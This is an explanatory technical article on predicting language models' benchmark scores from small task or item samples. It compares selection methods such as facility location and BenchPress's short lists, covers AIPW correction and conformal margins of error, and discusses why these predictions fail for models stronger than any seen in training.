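The search for a varied calibration set predates the current methods. In 2023, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* asked which subset of BIG-bench's 313 subtasks, called a "small-bench", to run on a new model family to predict the rest. The researchers held out one model family to guide the search and another to judge the result, and averaged over all 30 ways of assigning these two roles among their six families.

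They compared their subsets with BIG-bench Hard, a set of 24 tasks chosen for their difficulty. An eight-task subset, the best of 5,000 random draws, predicted the remaining tasks as well as BIG-bench Hard did. Random subsets of 16 tasks did equally well. BIG-bench Hard may have done badly partly because older models failed so many of its items, and such failures provide little information. Predictions of the remaining tasks from BIG-bench Hard also ranked a small Google model above GPT-3 Large, although GPT-3 Large was better on BIG-bench as a whole.

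Another method grouped similar tasks into clusters and took the task nearest the centre of each. It matched or beat the best of 5,000 random subsets, even though it didn't directly optimise prediction accuracy. Choosing only from tasks that had appeared in successful random subsets gave equal or better results. This is good evidence that diversity matters, and that a set also needs tasks whose results predict results on others. But the study covered only six model families, three of them closely related, so it can't show that a particular subset would work for other models.

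### A good stand-in predicts other tasks

Smola explains why diversity isn't enough. A set of tests might contain three almost identical chemistry tests, two other tests weakly related to them, an average of those two, and an outlier unrelated to the rest. After one chemistry test is chosen, a rule that seeks the most uncertain result picks the outlier, because the chemistry score doesn't help predict it. But the outlier's score doesn't help predict any other test. A rule that seeks the best coverage picks the average, because it helps predict both of the tests it combines.

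Smola recommends a method called facility location, which matches each benchmark with the selected benchmark it correlates with most, and chooses the set with the highest total correlation. On MMLU, it always chose the same five subjects. Two of these, professional psychology and miscellaneous, were between them the best match for 48 of the other 52 subjects.

Smola tested the selections on models that had not been used to choose them. The figures are the share of variance explained in the unselected scores, where 0 means no better than predicting the average and a negative figure means worse.

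| Collection | One chosen benchmark | One random | Five chosen | Five random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Tests of text-embedding models | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Earlier BenchPress matrix | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Choosing benchmarks carefully helps most when the budget covers only one or two. With five, the advantage over a random set was statistically significant only for the MMLU subjects. The BenchPress matrix then had 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with a third of the scores filled in. None of Smola's methods significantly beat random choice on it, because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to show which benchmarks predict which others.

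### BenchPress's short lists

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used their larger matrix to recommend benchmarks. They started with an empty list and repeatedly added whichever benchmark most reduced BenchPress's median error over all known scores. They did this once with every benchmark as a candidate and once with only 25 low-cost ones.

| Candidates | First five chosen | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 points |
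| 25 low-cost benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 points |

The first list covers science, expert knowledge, competitive programming, general knowledge and abstract puzzles. The second replaces the more expensive tests with code editing and mathematics. Checking all 53,130 possible sets of five low-cost benchmarks worked little or no better than adding benchmarks one at a time.

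The next choice on the low-cost list was AIME 2025, an earlier edition of a mathematics contest already on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos think it was chosen because it reduces noise, not because it measures a new ability. Each contest has only 30 problems, so adding a second makes the measurement more precise.

The two error figures are too optimistic as estimates for a new model, partly because, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge, they chose the lists and measured the errors on the same matrix. The lists may therefore partly fit chance patterns in that matrix. Smola's results suggest how large this problem can be. On the smaller BenchPress matrix, one set of five benchmarks should have explained 76% of the variance, based on the correlations used to choose it. On models left out of the choice, its predictions were slightly worse than predicting the average. Smola used a different prediction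 method and an older matrix, so this doesn't refute the new lists, but they still need a test on models that did not help choose them.

The other reason is that a revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. The 84 models have 2,604 known scores. If every model had all five scores on a list, 420 of the 2,604 errors, or 16%, would be zero. The reported median would then be about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict. If those errors roughly followed a bell curve, their median would be about 5.0 points for the first list and 5.8 for the low-cost one. The correction is smaller if some models lack some of the five scores.

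The same rule exaggerates the greedy lists' advantage over random lists. A typical benchmark in the matrix has scores for fewer than a quarter of the models, so five random benchmarks reveal only about 1.2 scores per model. Widely reported benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond reveal far more. Part of the greedy lists' lead therefore comes from choosing popular benchmarks, which give BenchPress more scores to predict from and produce more automatic zeros. Someone who can run any benchmark on a new model doesn't get these benefits from popularity, although having scores from many models does help BenchPress learn how a benchmark relates to others.

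Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the lists as specific to their May 2026 data and advise repeating the selection on other matrices.

### Tasks that nobody planned for

V-optimal selection, facility location and the BenchPress lists all depend on the choice of targets. To test the effect of too narrow a choice, Smola left out a group of benchmarks, such as one type of text-embedding task, during selection. The selected benchmarks then predicted the missing group about as well as a random set did.

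Krumdick and colleagues reduce this risk by targeting 112 tasks at once, which favours widely shared abilities. However, few of those tasks resemble long projects. Targeting only a few known tasks would improve predictions for them but leave more gaps elsewhere.

The law firm could spend most of its testing budget on public tasks that resemble its lease work, such as answering questions about long documents. If it also expects to use the model for work it can't yet describe, it should spend some of the budget on a wider mix of tasks and accept a somewhat less accurate forecast for the lease work.

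## Newer and stronger models, and whether stated margins of error hold

Most of the tests described so far drew the tested models from the same collection as the models used to train the predictor. A newly released model's results are harder to predict because it may be stronger than every model the predictor learned from. The predictor's usual margin of error may then be wrong as well.

### Stronger than every training model

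Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with 83 to 448 models on each. Each method estimated a tested model's score on the whole benchmark from that model's results on 50 items. This is interpolation, and Zhang and colleagues varied the models.

One test used a random three-quarters of the models for training and the rest for testing. The other used the weakest half for training and the strongest 30% for testing. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for six of the methods.

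| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the 50 results | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| IRT blended with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW (explained below) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With similar models, the regression on random items had 37% less error on average than the plain average. With stronger models, its error was about three times that of the plain average, and only AIPW still had a lower average error than the plain average.

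An invented example shows one reason regression fails. Suppose the training models average 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a 50-item sample has a standard error of about 7. A regression trained on these models should pull each sample score about a third of the way towards 45%, because extreme samples are often partly luck. It would predict about 72% for a new model that really scores 85%.

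With stronger models, the measured error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points when the number of items rose to 200. The pull should be much weaker with that many items, giving a prediction of about 81%, so there must be another cause. A likely one is that the regression learns each item's weight from the training models. If they all failed an item, it gets no weight, so a strong model's right answer to it doesn't raise the forecast.

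The plain average avoids both problems because it doesn't use other models. If the 50 items are a random sample, the average is unbiased for a model of any strength, and its error depends only on the model's success rate and the number of items. For stronger models, its error fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points when the sample grew from 50 to 200 items.

### Correcting the sample average

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) starts from the plain average and uses other models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. For each tested model, it fits a regression that predicts the model's result on an item from the training models' results on that item. With n items seen out of N, the estimate simplifies to

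sample average + ((N − n)/N) × (average forecast on unseen items − average forecast on seen items)

Dogwood was tested on 20 of the 200 items in the chemistry task and got 12 right. Suppose the regression's forecasts average 0.60 on those 20 items and 0.54 on the other 180, because the other models scored lower on those. The correction is 0.9 × (0.54 − 0.60), or −5.4 points, which lowers the estimate from 60% to 54.6%.

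The subtraction cancels any error in the regression's forecast of the model's overall level. If every forecast were 10 points too high, the averages would be 0.70 and 0.64, but the correction would stay the same. If the forecasts were unrelated to Dogwood's results, the correction would add a little noise but no lasting bias.

AIPW helps more when the regression's forecasts correlate more strongly with the model's actual results. On a large benchmark, it can reduce the variance by at most a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore cut the variance by at most a quarter, and the typical error by about 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured an average reduction of 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. With 200 items, the reductions were 12% and 2%. The gain for stronger models was modest but reliable, with AIPW beating the plain average on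 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

Running more items often reduces error more than changing the estimation method. With stronger models, the plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW on 50. Zhang and colleagues write that doubling the sample beats every other method even for similar models, but in their own averages for those models, the regression on 50 items had a lower error (2.9 points) than the plain average of 100 (3.3).

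### Is it strength or unfamiliarity?

A stronger model also tends to get different items right, so Zhang and colleagues measured how similar each tested model was to the training models, using the rate at which two models agree, corrected for chance. If two models each get 80% of items right, they would agree on 68% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Almost every method except the plain average had larger errors on less similar models. AIPW's errors grew too, although its average error stayed low.

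*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* considers a model's strength separately from whether it comes from a new family, which is one way a model can be unfamiliar. It used seven of the same benchmarks, with 30 training models and a tenth of the items revealed. Its best method chose informative items and used a flexible regression to combine them.

| Tested models | Best method | Plain average | AIPW |
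|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training models | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Top 30%, training models from the bottom 70% | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Top 30%, training models from the bottom half | 10.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

When the researchers instead removed a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, from the training data, the best method's error on that family stayed at 1.5 points on six of the benchmarks. A new developer therefore seems to affect the error much less than a new level of strength does. The data overlap with Zhang and colleagues' data, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than a test on fresh models would be.

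*Zipbench* (2026) reports a better result for stronger models. Its short tests, built using the weakest 75% of models, predicted the scores of the strongest 25% with an error of 3.2 points, almost the same as for weaker models. An IRT-based method had an error of 3.9 points in the same test. Together with the blended IRT method's 4.7 points in the first table, these results suggest that the large failures are specific to particular kinds of regression and matrix completion. IRT may do better because its formula extends to abilities above that of the strongest training model. But the comparison leaves out the plain average, so it doesn't show whether either method was worth using.

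### Twenty-seven newly released models

When a model has not attempted the target benchmark, there is no sample of its results to average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress, their matrix-completion method, in this situation on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and used it to predict the others.

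The median error was 9.20 points after one revealed score, 4.83 after five and 2.57 after ten. But these medians include each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, as do the figures for BenchPress's short lists of benchmarks. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 known scores, so after ten are revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zero. Its reported median error of 0.5 points is the eleventh smallest of the 21, which is the smallest error on any hidden score.

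A typical model in the test has 34 known scores. After ten are revealed, the reported median error falls at about the 29th percentile of the errors on the 24 hidden scores. The last column below uses this to estimate the median error on hidden scores alone, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Rough estimate for hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
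| 5 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The three models with the most known scores support this correction, because ten zeros affect their medians less. Their reported errors after ten scores were 5.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well above 2.57. A few scores still help a lot, but going from five to ten improves predictions much less than reported. The test also drops hidden scores that BenchPress can't predict, presumably including those on benchmarks with no scores from earlier models.

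### Newly released does not mean stronger

Zhang and colleagues found that prediction fails for stronger models, while BenchPress was fairly accurate for new ones. These results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of models. Zhang and colleagues tested only models that were stronger than every training model. The 27 new releases used to test BenchPress include small models such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, which are weaker than some earlier models. Many of the other releases had close competitors in the training data.

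GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano came out at about the same time, and BenchPress had data on about 50 earlier models for each. After one revealed score, the median error was 14.0 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for GPT-5 nano. After five, the median errors were 4.7 and 2.9. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the results are consistent with the idea that frontier models' scores are harder to predict.

The standard of success also depends on the alternative. A regression that is off by 6 points is a failure if estimating the score from 50 of the benchmark's items would give an error of 4.6 points, but it can be useful if the alternative is to guess the benchmark's average.

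### What makes a prediction unreliable

A user can't tell from an average error which predictions to trust. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for warning signs by removing parts of the data and checking whether BenchPress's errors changed. They counted a change only if it was statistically significant at the 0.01 level for both absolute and percentage errors.

| Change to the data | Effect on the error |
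|---|---|
| Remove three-quarters of the target benchmark's known scores | Rises |
| Remove benchmarks that correlate with the target at 0.85 or more | Rises |
| Remove all benchmarks in the target's category | No clear change |
| Hide three-quarters of the tested model's scores instead of half | Rises |
| Remove models that correlate with the tested one at 0.95 or more | Rises |
| Remove other models by the same developer | No clear change |
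| Learn from the oldest third of models instead of the middle third | Rises |

The last row covers predictions for the newest third of models, made after three scores from each were revealed. The result suggests that a score matrix becomes less useful as it ages, even if it contains many models.

The result for categories is more surprising. If the subject mattered, removing all the other mathematics benchmarks, for example, should make a mathematics score harder to predict. BenchPress can apparently draw on enough related scores in other categories, which is plausible given how strongly one general factor dominates the matrix. With only 43 benchmarks, the test could have missed a small effect. The result for developers is weaker evidence that developers don't matter, because it was close to the significance threshold when measured by percentage error (p = 0.011).

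Higher-scoring models were also easier to predict than lower-scoring ones. This doesn't contradict the difficulty of predicting models stronger than any already tested, because the matrix included other models as strong as these high scorers, but it would have no match for a model much stronger than all of them.

### Turning warning signs into a margin of error

Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined these signs into a risk score for each prediction, using a small neural network to estimate how large BenchPress's error is likely to be. The network's inputs include the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark, the strength of their closest correlations, and how much other methods' predictions differ from BenchPress's.

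The risk score separates better predictions from worse ones. The median error was 1.8 points on the lowest-risk fifth of predictions, 3.1 on the lowest-risk 60%, and 4.6 on all of them. However, agreement between methods is only partly reassuring, because methods that learn from the same weak models can all underestimate a strong one.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert the risk score into a trust probability, the chance that the prediction is within a chosen distance of the true score. They group past predictions with similar risk and count how many were that close. If 70 of 100 such predictions were within five points, a new prediction with similar risk gets a trust probability of 70%. They also ensure that a prediction with higher risk never gets a higher trust probability.

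The same risk score gives a conformal interval, a range that should contain the true test score a stated share of the time. For a 90% interval, the method divides the error of each past prediction by its risk score and finds the 90th percentile of these ratios. It then multiplies that percentile by the new prediction's risk score to get the margin of error. If the percentile is 3 and the risk score for Dogwood's contracts forecast is 4, the margin is 12 points, and the forecast of 58.5% becomes a range from 46.5% to 70.5%.

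BenchPress's real 90% intervals extend about 13.5 points either side of the prediction. An interval this wide can rule out a very poor score but often can't show which of two good models is better.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked 80% intervals on 23 well-covered benchmarks and found that between 79.8% and 80.0% of hidden scores fell inside them. As the number of known scores on the target benchmark rose from 5 to 20, the median interval width fell from 32 to 23 points. But the hidden scores came from the same matrix as the scores used to set the margins. The test on 27 new releases measured the size of the errors but did not check any intervals.

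### Why the intervals need familiar cases

The guarantee behind conformal intervals requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable, so the sizes of the errors wouldn't help someone pick out the new case. The guarantee holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the predictor is poor.

Suppose there are 99 past ratios of error to risk score and one new, unobserved ratio. If all 100 are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new ratio is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If the margin is set using the 90th smallest past ratio, the new ratio is within that margin exactly when it ranks among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has a probability of 90%. This holds even for a poor predictor, whose larger past ratios would give it wider intervals.

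The argument assumes that all ranks are equally likely, which fails for a model stronger than every training model. Predictions for such a model tend to have larger errors, so its ratio is more likely to rank high, and the probability of falling within the margin drops below 90%. The risk score can compensate only if it rises enough for such models, but the network that produces it was trained only on past errors.

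The regression in the first table had an average error of 2.9 points for similar models. If those errors followed a bell curve, a 90% margin of error would be about 6 points. For stronger models, the average error was 13.6 points, more than twice that margin, so most of the actual scores would probably have fallen outside it.

A new kind of task can break exchangeability in the same way. BenchPress sets its margins using published benchmarks, and the law firm's lease work isn't a random draw from them. The model-task interaction could be much larger for leases, and past errors on mathematics and coding can't rule that out.

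Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to the average over all cases. Intervals that contain the true score 95% of the time for nine-tenths of cases and 45% of the time for the rest still achieve 90% overall, and the rest could be the frontier models that interest users most. The errors also aren't independent. If BenchPress underestimates a model on one benchmark, it probably underestimates that model on others, so a user who predicts 20 scores for one new model could find that most of the intervals miss the true scores.

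The margins could be improved by setting them from past releases, predicting each model only from earlier ones. With 27 releases and one prediction from each, the 26th smallest ratio would give a margin that holds with probability 26/28, or 93%. This would rely on a weaker assumption, that the next release differs from its predecessors about as much as past releases did.

That assumption has failed before. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted models' ability on hard items by having a language model compare how they solved easy ones. It set up the predictions using models from the previous six months. In the main tests, the error did not grow as the tested models moved further ahead of the strongest earlier model, so greater strength alone did not make the method fail.

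For five of the first reasoning models of early 2025, the method underestimated mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units on an item response theory (IRT) ability scale. Its typical error on three other models from the same period was about 0.5 units, which would imply a 90% margin of about 0.8, so all five reasoning models would have fallen far outside the margin. Hiding the reasoning models' reasoning text roughly halved their squared error, but it was still much larger than for the other models.

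Sampling items from the target task does not depend on past models in this way. It requires only that the sampled items represent the rest of the task. If Dogwood answered 50 randomly chosen lease questions and got about 70% right, the 90% margin would be roughly 11 points. That is narrower than BenchPress's typical margin, and it would be just as valid if Dogwood were unlike any earlier model.
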